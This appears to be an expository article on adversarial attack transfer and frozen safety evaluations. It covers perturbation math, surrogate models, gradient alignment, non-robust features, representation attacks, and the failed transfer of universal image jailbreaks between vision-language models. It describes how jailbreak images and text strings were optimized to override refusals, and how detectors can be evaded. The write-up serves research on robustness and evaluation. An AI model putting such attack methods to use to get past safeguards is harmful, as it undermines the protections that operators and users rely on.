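# Transfer of adversarial attacks across domains and reuse of frozen safety evaluations

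## What attack transfer and frozen evaluations are

An adversarial attack deliberately changes a machine-learning model's input to try to make the model err. Attack transfer occurs when such an attack works on a model other than the one the attacker built it on. A frozen evaluation is a safety test whose inputs, scoring rule and pass mark stay unchanged and whose result people keep relying on, perhaps for a newer model or a different group of users. The two subjects are related because both concern whether a result from one distribution of data (one kind of photograph, one population of users) still holds on another.

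### Perturbations, surrogates and targets

The best-known example starts with a photograph of a panda, which the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, added a pattern too faint for a person to notice. GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon with high confidence, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) recount in their review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. The added pattern is an adversarial perturbation, a small and deliberately chosen change that makes a model err. Goodfellow and his co-authors computed it with one formula:

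$$\eta = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $J$ the loss that training reduces. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each pixel moves up or down by the same amount, $\epsilon$. This limit on how far any pixel can move is called the perturbation budget. For the panda it was 0.007, roughly the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Researchers often state the limit on the 0–255 pixel scale instead, where 10 and 16 are common values.

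The panda attack was untargeted: any wrong label would do. A targeted attack has to produce a label the attacker chose beforehand, which is far harder to transfer to another model. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested both kinds on five networks, using 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Untargeted images, each built on a single network, misled another network in 61% to 95% of cases. Targeted images made another network give the chosen label in 0% to 4% of cases. The pixel changes were large, averaging about 23 levels out of 255. Building each targeted image on four networks at once, with somewhat larger changes, raised its success rate on the fifth to between 11% and 46%.

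An attacker needs the model's parameters to use the formula above, and owners of commercial systems rarely share them. So the attacker develops the attack on a surrogate model and then tries it on the target model. The surrogate can be a public network or one that the attacker trains to imitate the target. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, trained a simple surrogate for each of two classifiers, one hosted by Amazon and one by Google, using 800 of the classifier's answers. The altered inputs they produced made the Amazon classifier err 96.19% of the time and the Google classifier 88.94% of the time.

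Researchers discovered transfer at the same time as adversarial perturbations. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that images computed to make one network misclassify them often had the same effect on other networks, including those with a different number of layers or different training images. The 2014 formula reduced the computation needed to produce such images. In May 2016, Papernot and colleagues showed that transfer also occurs with models other than neural networks. For example, a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the samples they had made for a logistic regression model. That October, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one fixed pattern could change the label a network gave to most photographs. In November, Liu and colleagues studied transfer between large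 ImageNet models.

The universal pattern spared attackers the new computation that earlier methods needed for every image. The algorithm goes through a set of training photographs one at a time. If the current pattern fails to change a photograph's label, the algorithm adds the smallest change that does, then shrinks the total back under the cap. It repeats the whole pass until the pattern works on enough of the photographs. With 10,000 training photographs and a cap of 10, the resulting patterns changed between 78% and 94% of labels on 50,000 photographs not used to compute them, depending on the network. The patterns also transferred fairly well between networks, and one computed on VGG-19 changed at least 53% of the labels on each of five others.

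### Three kinds of transfer

"Transfer" can refer to reusing an attack in a very similar setting or a very different one. The most similar is another model trained on the same data, and even there success varies a lot. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks a common attack that applies the 2014 formula in repeated small steps. The attack fooled its own surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.9% of images. The same images fooled VGG-16, an older network of a related design, 57.9% of the time and ViT, which has a quite different architecture, 14.5% of the time. All three models sort photographs into the same ImageNet classes.

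A target may also have been trained for the same task on a different dataset. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into two halves. Images built on a network trained on the first half caused 26.2% errors in a differently shaped network trained on that same half, but only 5.9% in an identically shaped network trained on the other half. The gap was smaller for images built on the differently shaped network, which caused 6.25% errors in the network trained on the same half and 5.1% in the one trained on the other half. This is a mild version of the problem, because two halves of one collection are about as alike as two datasets can be.

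Attacks can also transfer to another domain or task. Papernot and colleagues had described transfer only between models that perform the same task. Naseer and colleagues (2019) dropped this condition in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, training a perturbation generator on paintings, comics or chest X-rays and using it against classifiers of natural photographs. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer ...?* (2021) reports that even targeted attacks can work between two models that share no labels. Wiyatno and colleagues also include transfer between tasks, for example from a model that outlines objects to one that detects them.

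Studies that mix these distances can't be compared, and the literature does mix them. Wiyatno and colleagues, for example, put models trained on the same data and models trained on different subsets of it in one category, and transfer between learning techniques in another. Some experiments can't be sorted by distance at all. Liu and colleagues sent their targeted images to Clarifai.com, a commercial labelling service whose labels differ from ImageNet's. They did not know its training data, so nobody outside the company could determine the distance between its model and the networks used to build the images. Of the images built on several networks at once, 76% received labels irrelevant to the picture and 18% received a label close to the target label, by the researchers' own subjective judgement.

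If one paper reports 40% and another 20%, the difference may just as easily come from the target's architecture, the cap, or which images the researchers kept as from the datasets. Wang and colleagues say the lack of standard criteria has led to biased assessments of attacks in their field. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes the same complaint about tests of generative AI. It compares the problem to claiming that one medical treatment is better than another based on two-year survival under one and three-year survival under the other, a claim readers would dismiss.

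### What a frozen evaluation fixes

Suppose a bank tests its customer-service chatbot in January by sending it 500 harmful requests. A second language model judges whether the chatbot complied with each one, and the bank approves the chatbot if it complied with at most 2% of them. The bank still cites this result in December.

The frozen parts are the test inputs (the 500 requests), the judge (the second model), the threshold (2%) and the version of the chatbot under test. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a system's response as depending on both its weights and its configuration, which includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and the temperature (how random the replies are). A bank that rewrites the system prompt in March is therefore running a different version from the one it tested.

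Freezing a test saves the cost of new labels. It also makes two versions of a chatbot comparable, at least on the requests in the test, because both face the same requests and the same judge. But a test can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a definition of bad behaviour that counts any reply containing the word "hibiscus", which is precise but useless as a measure of safety.

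Between January and December, several things can change while the test stands still:

- The inputs. Customers start to write in another language, or to paste in long documents, and the 500 requests contain nothing of the sort.
- The mix of users. Each type of message looks as it did before, but the hostile share goes up or down.
- The meaning of harm. The bank's policy or the law changes, and the judge goes on applying the old rule. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the true success criterion, for instance an expert's reading of the current policy, from the judge that stands in for it. If only the criterion moves, the judge's error grows and the score gives no sign of it.
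- The model. The supplier ships new weights or the bank alters the configuration. Running the old test again on the new version deals with this change and with none of the others.
- The attacker. People learn how the defence works and design attacks against it in particular.

Early examples of that last change come from image classifiers. Wiyatno and colleagues describe a detector that compares a classifier's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy and flags the image if the two differ too much. It caught several standard attacks designed without knowledge of it. An attacker who knew about the detector could evade it by also optimizing the attack to keep the two outputs close. Another detector, trained on perturbations of one size, missed smaller ones, so an attacker could evade it without knowing about it.

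A frozen evaluation and a transferred attack therefore both rely on a result from one setting holding in another, but the attack can be useful even if it rarely works, because the attacker can discard every failure. If an attack works on 2% of tries, and the tries are independent, then 50 tries give about a 64% chance of at least one success ($1 - 0.98^{50}$). That figure is probably too high for repeated tries at the same request, which tend to fail together, but an attacker who needs only one harmful answer can move on to another request. The bank needs its estimate to be accurate. If the true rate among December's customers is 6% and not 2%, the bank has been misled, even though 94% of harmful requests still fail. Evidence that attacks transfer is therefore weak evidence that evaluations do, since a 10% transfer rate may be plenty for an attacker, but a safety score has to hold for far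 more than a tenth of users to be useful.

### The measures

The fooling rate is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes once the attacker adds the perturbation. Suppose an attack on 1,000 photographs changes the surrogate's label on 800 and the target's label on 360, with 320 photographs in both groups. The fooling rate on the target is 360 out of 1,000, or 36%, by the definition that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) counts only the examples that had already fooled the surrogate, which gives 320 out of 800, or 40%.

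Both numbers need to be compared with a random-noise baseline, because noise under the same cap will also change some labels. If noise changes 180 of the 1,000, half of the 36% is not due to the attacker's skill. Naseer and colleagues reported that, with a cap of 10, their attack trained on chest X-rays changed 22.00% of ResNet-50's labels on natural photographs, while Gaussian noise changed 18.06%. With a cap of 32, the noise alone changed 47.21%. In the digit experiment of Szegedy and colleagues, transferred images caused 5.9% errors, while noise of about the same strength caused 2.4%. The gains over noise were therefore similar, at 3.9 percentage points for the X-ray attack with a cap of 10 and 3.5 for the digit attack, although the headline rates differ almost fourfold. The gain was much larger for a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fooled a network on 85% of images, while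 random patterns of equal length fooled it on 10%.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the outcome the attacker wanted, as decided by a stated judge. For images, the judge can be a simple comparison between the target's label and the true one. Wang and colleagues count any mismatch as a success, which includes photographs the target already got wrong before the attack unless someone removes them first. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only photographs that all five of their networks classified correctly. For language models, the judge is a person, another model or a crude keyword search. The term "attack success rate" is also used both for rates that count only the first reply and for rates that count the best of many replies, which measure different things.

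Guard classifiers, the separate models that flag harmful messages before the main model acts on them, need two further measures. Suppose 10,000 messages arrive and 100 are harmful. The guard flags 90 of the harmful ones, a true-positive rate of 90%, and 99 of the 9,900 benign ones, a false-positive rate of 1%. Together, these two rates are the guard's operating point. Of the 189 flagged messages, 48% are harmful. If only 10 of the 10,000 messages are harmful, the same guard flags 9 of them and about 100 benign ones, so only 8% of flagged messages are harmful. Both rates are unchanged, but the staff who review flagged messages now read about 11 benign ones for each harmful one, up from about one.

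The other measure is AUROC, the probability that the guard scores a random harmful message above a random benign one. If three harmful messages score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three benign ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful message scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 0.89. A threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three harmful messages. If an update to the guard halves every score, AUROC is still 0.89 because the order of the messages does not change, but the 0.5 threshold no longer catches any harmful messages because the highest score is now 0.45.

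## Why a perturbation made for one model can fool another

A perturbation transfers when two models respond similarly to the same small change in the input. Two linear models are the simplest case, and a few lines of algebra give the exact condition for transfer.

### Two linear models

The surrogate has a weight vector $w$ and the target has a weight vector $v$, each with one number per pixel. The target multiplies each pixel of an image $x$ by its weight and adds up the results to get a score, $v \cdot x$. A score above zero means "cat" and one below zero means "dog". For a cat that the target labels correctly, the score is also the margin, which is how far the score has to fall before the label changes.

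The attacker knows only $w$ and may move the image by a total distance $e$. The surrogate's score falls fastest if the attacker moves the image directly against $w$, so the best perturbation is $-e\,w/\|w\|$. The target's score then changes by

$$v \cdot \left(-e\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}\right) = -e\,\|v\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $v$. The attack transfers if $e\,\|v\|\cos\theta$ is larger than the target's margin.

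Suppose $e\,\|v\| = 2$ and the margin is 1. For the attack to work, the cosine then has to exceed 0.5, an angle of less than 60 degrees. At a cosine of 0.8, the score falls by 1.6, from 1 to −0.6, and the target misclassifies the cat as a dog. At a cosine of 0.3, the score only falls to 0.4 and the label stays the same. The length of $w$ does not appear in the formula, so it makes no difference how strongly the surrogate reacts to the attack. A target with larger weights, and so a larger $\|v\|$, is easier to fool from any surrogate.

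The formula also implies that random noise is a weak attack. In an image of 784 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in many of these experiments, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{784}$, or 0.036, with any fixed vector. Noise of the same length would move the target's score by about 0.07, and half the time in the wrong direction. The failed attack with a cosine of 0.3 moves the score about eight times as far.

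### Gradient alignment

A deep network has no single weight vector, but for small changes to the input its loss is roughly linear, and the gradient plays the part of $v$. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, used this approximation to estimate how much a transferred attack of length $\epsilon$ raises the target's loss:

$$\Delta\ell \approx \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|\cos\theta$$

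Here $\nabla_x \ell$ is the target's gradient and $\theta$ is the angle between the two models' gradients at that image. An attacker with the target's parameters would have a cosine of 1, so the cosine is the fraction of the direct attack's effect that the transferred attack achieves. If the cosine is 0.4, the transferred attack raises the loss 40% as much as the direct attack. Demontis and her co-authors call this cosine gradient alignment. Gu and colleagues describe a similar ratio that compares the losses the two attacks actually cause, so it doesn't depend on the linear approximation.

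To test the formula, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using separate sets of 5,900 images for the surrogates and targets. The classifiers included linear models, support vector machines, small neural networks and random forests. The attacker never queried the target. When the gradients of the surrogate and target were better aligned, the perturbations made for each were more similar, and the transferred attack came closer to the error rate of a direct attack. Both correlations were statistically significant. Their experiment on Android malware, where the attacker could only add features to a program, gave similar results.

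The researchers also trained a simple and a complex version of each type of classifier. The complex version could fit its training data more freely, which they controlled with settings such as weight decay. Complex targets had larger gradients and were easier to fool, as the formula implies. But complex surrogates were worse for building attacks, because their loss is bumpy. An attack that follows the gradient uphill soon stops at a nearby peak, which may exist only in that model. A simple surrogate has a smoother loss, so the attack ends up further from the original image and in a place where other models also tend to err.

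Researchers measured how bumpy each surrogate's loss was by training the surrogate on ten different samples of data and recording how much its loss at a given point varied. Attacks made on surrogates with more variable losses transferred worse. Attacks made on simple surrogates transferred about as well when the surrogates were trained on only 20% of the data. These comparisons are only valid within one type of classifier. For example, one of the logistic models had the largest gradients of all, but it wasn't the easiest to fool.

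All of these models were small and chose between two labels, so they differ from modern image classifiers, but larger networks provide related evidence. Gu and colleagues review attacks that randomly resize and pad the image while creating the perturbation, which keeps it from depending too closely on the surrogate. Transfer improves considerably as the attacker does this more often, while success on the surrogate drops only mildly.

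Gradient alignment can't be the whole explanation, because the digit attacks also fooled random forests, which have no gradient. In one tree, a digit counted as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The digit attacks changed nearly every pixel, so they were likely to cross a threshold like this on every path through a tree. The malware attacks changed only a few features, and the forests were much more robust to them.

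### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

If an attack only needs a large enough cosine with the gradient, many different perturbations should work. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved that at most $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient. A required cosine of 0.5 allows four such directions, and 0.15 allows 44.

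They then counted these directions in two networks trained on handwritten digits. On average, they found 44.28 perpendicular perturbations per image that fooled the surrogate, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the perturbations fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. The shared region was smaller for two convolutional networks, the type then standard for images. Only 2.24 of 15.18 directions transferred between them, although random mixtures still fooled the target 63% of the time.

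Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image has to move before each model changes its label. In the direction of the attack, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the surrogate's. Their perturbations had length 5, enough to go well past both. When the target had undergone adversarial training, which uses perturbed images with correct labels, the gap between the boundaries grew to 0.63, still far too small to stop a perturbation of that length. The boundaries of most pairs of models were also close in other directions, including random ones, so the models' similarity was not limited to the directions used for attacks.

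The same researchers made a perturbation without using any model. They averaged all the 3s and all the 7s in a set of handwritten digits, and shifted each digit by a length of 4 along the difference between the two averages, towards the other class. The accuracy of a linear model fell from 98.2% to 39%, and that of a fully connected network from 99.3% to 43%. The accuracy of a convolutional network fell less, from 99.9% to 76%. Almost any accurate model of this task has to react to the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, so an attack along that difference works on many of them. In this case at least, the models' gradients align because the models learned from data with the same structure.

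### Non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues developed this idea into a general account of adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the animal looks. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

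$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

A useful feature is robust if some of that correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A feature is non-robust if it helps to classify ordinary images but a small perturbation can reverse what it indicates. Ordinary training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so the classifier will use patterns too faint for people to see as readily as it uses ears and tails. Two classifiers trained on similar data are likely to pick up similar faint patterns, and a perturbation that reverses what those patterns indicate will fool both.

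The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers trained an ordinary classifier, perturbed each training image slightly until the classifier assigned it to a different class, and relabelled the image with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It was right 63.3% of the time when they had chosen the new classes at random, and 43.7% when they had used a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog a cat. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

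The fixed rule is the stricter test. A network that learned from the visible parts of those images would learn to label dogs as cats, and would do worse than guessing on real photographs. To reach 43.7% accuracy, the network must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for unaltered images of the same class.

To connect this to transfer, the researchers trained five different architectures on the fixed-rule images, which they had made with ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that learned more from these images. This fits the idea that transfer depends on shared non-robust features. But with only five architectures, similarity to ResNet-50 in some other respect could produce the same pattern.

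The journal *Distill* published objections and replies in August 2019. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, argued that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. In a random-label experiment with 88% accuracy, he attributed at least 23.5 percentage points to such traces. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted that this can happen when the new labels are random, but replied that the fixed rule guards against it. Under that rule, the robust features point to the wrong class, and a small perturbation can't reverse them. Their reply seems logically sound to me, and it makes 43.7% the better figure to rely on.

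Preetum Nakkiran raised another objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) by building adversarial examples that barely transfer. He adjusted each perturbation to fool one network but not ten others with the same architecture. With perturbations capped at 8, a standard targeted attack fooled its own network 99.6% of the time and a newly trained one 52.1% of the time, while his attack fooled them 98.6% and 0.8% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his perturbations, the new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly. These perturbations exploited quirks of a single network and contained almost nothing that another network could learn from.

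Nakkiran also showed that such quirks can arise when the data have no fragile features. He generated nearly all-black and nearly all-white images and mislabeled 10% of them. A simple linear rule separates the two kinds even after a perturbation of 0.9 per pixel. He then trained a network until it had memorized the wrong labels, and a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image.

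Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that many adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, and that fixing a model's bugs would therefore not remove them. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's images fit their account of transfer, because the perturbations that a new network learned nothing from were also the ones that didn't transfer. I think his result is better evidence about transfer than the comparison of five architectures, because he changed the perturbations while keeping the architecture the same.

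His figures for the standard attack are less favourable to the original account. In his replication with the fixed rule, the new network gave 23.7% of ordinary photographs the correct label and 40.4% the shifted label, which it had learned from the visible content. Visible features therefore influenced the network more than the perturbations did. When the attack limited the total length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, the network gave 33.2% the correct label and 27.3% the shifted one. Perturbations carry usable information about the class, but how much a network relies on it varies with the attack.

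Later work has mostly refined the distinction. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports that some non-robust features are entangled with robust ones, and uses this to build targeted attacks that transfer well. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are generally useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps both explanations and separates attacks that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular set of weights.

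### When two models share few features

The account also implies something about surrogates and targets from different domains. Suppose a fraction $a$ of the surrogate's squared gradient lies along features that both models use, and a fraction $b$ of the target's does. Suppose also that the remaining parts of the two gradients have nothing in common, and that within the shared part the gradients have a cosine of $c$. The overall cosine is then

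$$\cos\theta = c\sqrt{ab}$$

In the example with two linear models, the cosine had to exceed 0.5. If the models agree fully on the shared features ($c = 1$), those features must account for more than half of each gradient's squared length. If they account for only a fifth, the cosine is 0.2 and the target's score falls by 0.4 when it needs to fall by 1. The attacker could make up the difference with a perturbation two and a half times as long, but a budget that large also makes random noise more damaging. Transfer between distant domains should therefore be weaker, require larger budgets and have a smaller advantage over noise.

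If there is no overlap, transfer should fail even when both models are easy to fool directly. Tramèr and colleagues constructed such a case. They began with a linear model and a quadratic model that told 3s from 7s, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the two had the same sign in a 7 and opposite signs in a 3. A quadratic model can identify the digit by multiplying the two pixels, but a linear model can't use them. After training on the altered images, each model could still be fooled by small perturbations, but perturbations made for one didn't fool the other.

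This example is artificial, and the researchers left open whether any real dataset behaves the same way. But it does show that an attack can fail to transfer between two models even when both are accurate on the same task and vulnerable to direct attack. The formula also has no term for the kind of image the attacker uses, so a generator trained on other image domains could still produce attacks that transfer if the surrogate model it was trained against shares features with the target.

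### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

The attacks described so far change the input, which has the same form for both models. An attacker can also change a representation, the list of numbers that a network computes from its input at an intermediate layer. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that these attacks don't transfer unless the two models arrange their representations similarly.

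Their argument begins with a network that turns an input $x$ into a representation $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers and then computes an output from it:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

A second network uses the same representation after a rotation (or a reflection), written as a matrix $Q$. Its representation is $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and its output weights are $Q^{T}w$. The change to the weights cancels the change to the representation, so the two networks give identical outputs for every input. If $x + \delta$ fools one network, it also fools the other, so the attack transfers exactly.

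Now the attacker adds $\delta$ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by $w \cdot \delta$. The second network's output changes by $(Q^{T}w) \cdot \delta$, which equals $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. Nothing cancels the rotation this time, because the attacker added $\delta$ after the second network had already rotated its representation. The most damaging $\delta$ of a given length points along $w$ (or directly against it, if the attacker wants a lower output). The effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, is then

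$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2} = \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. This is the same cosine as in the case of two linear models, but now it compares how the networks read their representations. One pair of networks can therefore have a cosine of 1 for attacks on the input and close to 0 for attacks on the representation.

If $Q$ is a random rotation, $R$ behaves like one coordinate of a random arrow of length 1 in $H$ dimensions. Its average is zero, and half the time it is negative, which means that the attack pushes the second network's output the opposite way. The average size of $R$, ignoring its sign, is about

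$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For $H = 4096$, a common width for language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, this is about 0.012, so an attack on the representation would typically keep about 1% of its effect.

Gupta and colleagues head this result with the statement that the harm falls exponentially with the dimension, but their formula gives a much slower decline. The average size of $R$ falls with the square root of $H$, so a representation four times as wide only halves it. What falls exponentially is the probability of strong transfer, for which they prove the bound

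$$\Pr\,(|R| \geq t) \leq 2\exp\left(-\frac{(H-1)\,t^2}{2}\right)$$

Increasing $H$ from 1024 to 4096 reduces the average from about 0.025 to 0.012. The bound on the chance that at least a tenth of the effect survives falls from 1.2% to about 3 in a billion.

The paper acknowledges that real networks don't compute exactly the same function and that they differ by more than a rotation. The researchers therefore trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, each about 95% accurate, that differed only in their random starting point. They used between one and seven of these networks as surrogates to optimize a single perturbation that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another chosen class. The perturbation worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the remaining networks when it was added to the pixels. When they added it at an intermediate layer instead, it still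 worked on the surrogates but much less often on the other networks, and larger perturbations and more surrogates didn't improve transfer. Attacks on the first layer they tried, close to the input, occasionally transferred.

Attacks should transfer easily between ten networks with the same design and training data, so the failure of the intermediate-layer attacks to transfer is fairly strong evidence for the distinction. The success of the pixel attacks is less informative because the perturbations were large. If pixels are scaled from 0 to 1, even the experiment's smallest cap, 0.25, allows a change of about 64 levels out of 255.

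The researchers found a similar pattern when they attacked eight language models with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers given to the model in place of word representations. Soft prompts optimized on one model mostly had no effect on others of the same width. They did transfer among 13 closely related versions of one Llama model, most of them made by further training on three small datasets. Given the same text, any two of these versions produced representations with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for models that different companies trained independently.

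Some of the independent pairs also scored as high as 0.99 on another measure of similarity, centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA ignores rotations, so two models can score as nearly identical even when their representations point in unrelated directions, as in the mathematical example. However, the soft prompts' success on the original model varied a lot from one run to the next.

### Image attacks on vision-language models

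Gupta and her co-authors were trying to explain why image jailbreaks had failed to transfer between vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. In *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) optimized images to act as jailbreaks for any harmful request, and tested these images on more than 40 openly available models. The images worked on the surrogates, the one or several models used to optimize them, but had little or no effect on any others. This was true even when the surrogate and target shared an image-processing component or a language model.

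Schaeffer and colleagues found that attacks transferred partially between models with identical pretraining and starting weights that had then learned from slightly different image-and-text data. They also found partial transfer between checkpoints, which are copies of a single model saved at different points in its training. They could improve transfer to a particular target considerably by attacking a larger group of models that were all very similar to it.

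Gupta and colleagues explain this by treating the image as a kind of representation. In the models they studied, a vision encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, and a projector then converts that list into the form in which the language model receives words. They argue that text is the language model's real input, while an image is more like a direct change to its internal activity.

Several results fit this explanation. The researchers optimized a string of text on two of 16 vision-language models at a time, then tested it on the other 14 without any image. Success on the 14 ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the target contained the same language model as the two used for optimization. Text attacks could therefore transfer between models of a kind that had resisted image attacks. The two exceptions that Schaeffer and his co-authors found also fit, because models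 with the same starting weights are the most likely to have similar representations. Sharing a vision encoder and a language model wouldn't be enough for an attack to transfer if the projector between them had developed differently.

Even so, I don't find the explanation fully convincing. Both models receive the same pixels, so by the paper's own definition a change to the pixels is an attack on the input. In the mathematical example, such an attack transfers exactly because the two networks are the same function of the input. If image attacks fail to transfer between real vision-language models, the most direct explanation is that the models are not similar enough as functions of the pixels. Gradient alignment already covers that case, without reclassifying the image as something other than an input. Pixel attacks also transfer between ordinary image classifiers, so changing pixels does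 not in itself prevent transfer.

In the paper's experiment, no two of the models compared had similar representations of the same pictures immediately after the projector. The paper's hypothesis would suggest that attacks at this point should not transfer. But when the researchers optimized perturbations there, using only the language model that follows, the attacks did transfer. The abstract attributes this to alignment after the projector, which is hard to reconcile with the similarity measurements.

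One way to resolve this is to separate where a model places a picture in its representation space from how the rest of the model processes that position. Two projectors can place the same photograph in different positions, while two similar language models still respond in the same way to a given change. The formula for $R$ depends on how the representation is processed. In the mathematical example, placement and processing always change together because the output weights rotate with the representation, but in a model assembled from separately trained parts, one can change without the other. On this reading, the projector is still the likely obstacle to transferring image attacks, since it determines how a change in the pixels alters the language model's input.

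The purpose of the attack seems to matter too. Gupta and her co-authors list earlier studies in which adversarial images did transfer between vision-language models. Some of those attacks changed the meaning of the picture, some aimed for toxic output in general, and others were built for one specific request. Schaeffer's team had attempted something much harder, a single image that would override the model's refusals for any request. Gupta and her co-authors leave open which of these differences matters most, but if images always behaved like representations, the easier attacks should have failed to transfer too. A more direct test would measure the cosine between two models' pixel gradients for each kind of attack and check whether it is close to zero only where transfer fails.

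## Image attacks trained on one domain and used on another

An attacker who has neither the target photograph classifier nor its training photographs needs other images to develop the attack on and a surrogate model to develop it against. The surrogate's training data matter much more than these images. Many of the highest success rates in this literature come from experiments that took only the images from another domain and used a surrogate trained on data from the target's domain.

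### Training a generator on paintings

Naseer and colleagues trained a generator, a network that takes an image and returns an altered version of it. The surrogate was a finished classifier whose parameters stayed fixed. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pass a batch of source images, such as paintings, through the generator, which may change any pixel by any amount.
2. Pull every pixel back to within the perturbation budget. With a cap of 10, a pixel that started at 120 and that the generator moved to 200 ends up at 130.
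3. Give the surrogate both the original and the perturbed image, and compute a loss from the two sets of scores.
4. Adjust the generator's parameters to increase this loss.

The source images need no labels, because the surrogate's prediction for the original image serves as the label. An ImageNet classifier assigns every painting to one of its 1,000 classes, whatever the painting shows, and the generator learns to perturb the painting so that the classifier assigns it to a different class. After training, the generator can perturb a new photograph in a single pass.

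The loss in step 3 is what the researchers call relativistic. Let $a_k$ be the surrogate's score for class $k$ on the original image, $a'_k$ its score on the perturbed image, and $y$ the class it predicted for the original. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}}$$

Ordinary cross-entropy has the same form but uses only the perturbed scores $a'_k$. The difference matters most early in training. Suppose there are three classes with original scores of 5, 1 and 1, and the generator has not yet changed the image. The surrogate gives the first class a probability of 96.5%, so the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to that class's score is 0.035 in size. In the relativistic loss, all three differences are zero, so the classes count as equally likely and the gradient is 0.67 in size, which gives the generator a training signal about 19 times as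 strong.

The researchers tested the new relativistic loss by training generators on paintings to attack ResNet-152, an ImageNet classifier. The fooling rate on VGG-16 rose from 79.21% with ordinary cross-entropy to 86.95% with the relativistic loss, and it rose by 7 to 9 percentage points on three other networks. Naseer and colleagues attribute the improvement to a signal that doesn't depend on the source domain, but stronger gradients could have the same effect, and this comparison used only one source domain. In a supplementary experiment that tests their claim more closely, they split ImageNet into two sets of 500 classes and trained networks from scratch on each. Attacks trained with the relativistic loss also transferred better to unseen classes.

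### What the 99% figure measures

The paper's abstract gives success rates of up to about 99%, with a cap of 10, for attacks learned on paintings, cartoons or medical images. The surrogates used to get these rates were trained on ImageNet, which is also the target domain. A generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 fooled that network on 99.58% of ImageNet photographs. It fooled VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, on 98.97% and ResNet-152 on 47.90%.

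Using images from another domain made little difference here. When ImageNet photographs replaced the paintings and VGG-16 remained the surrogate, the rates were 99.44% on VGG-19 and 52.64% on ResNet-152. Comics gave higher rates than the photographs on both targets. The attacker in these experiments needed a classifier already trained on the target's photographs, but not the photographs themselves.

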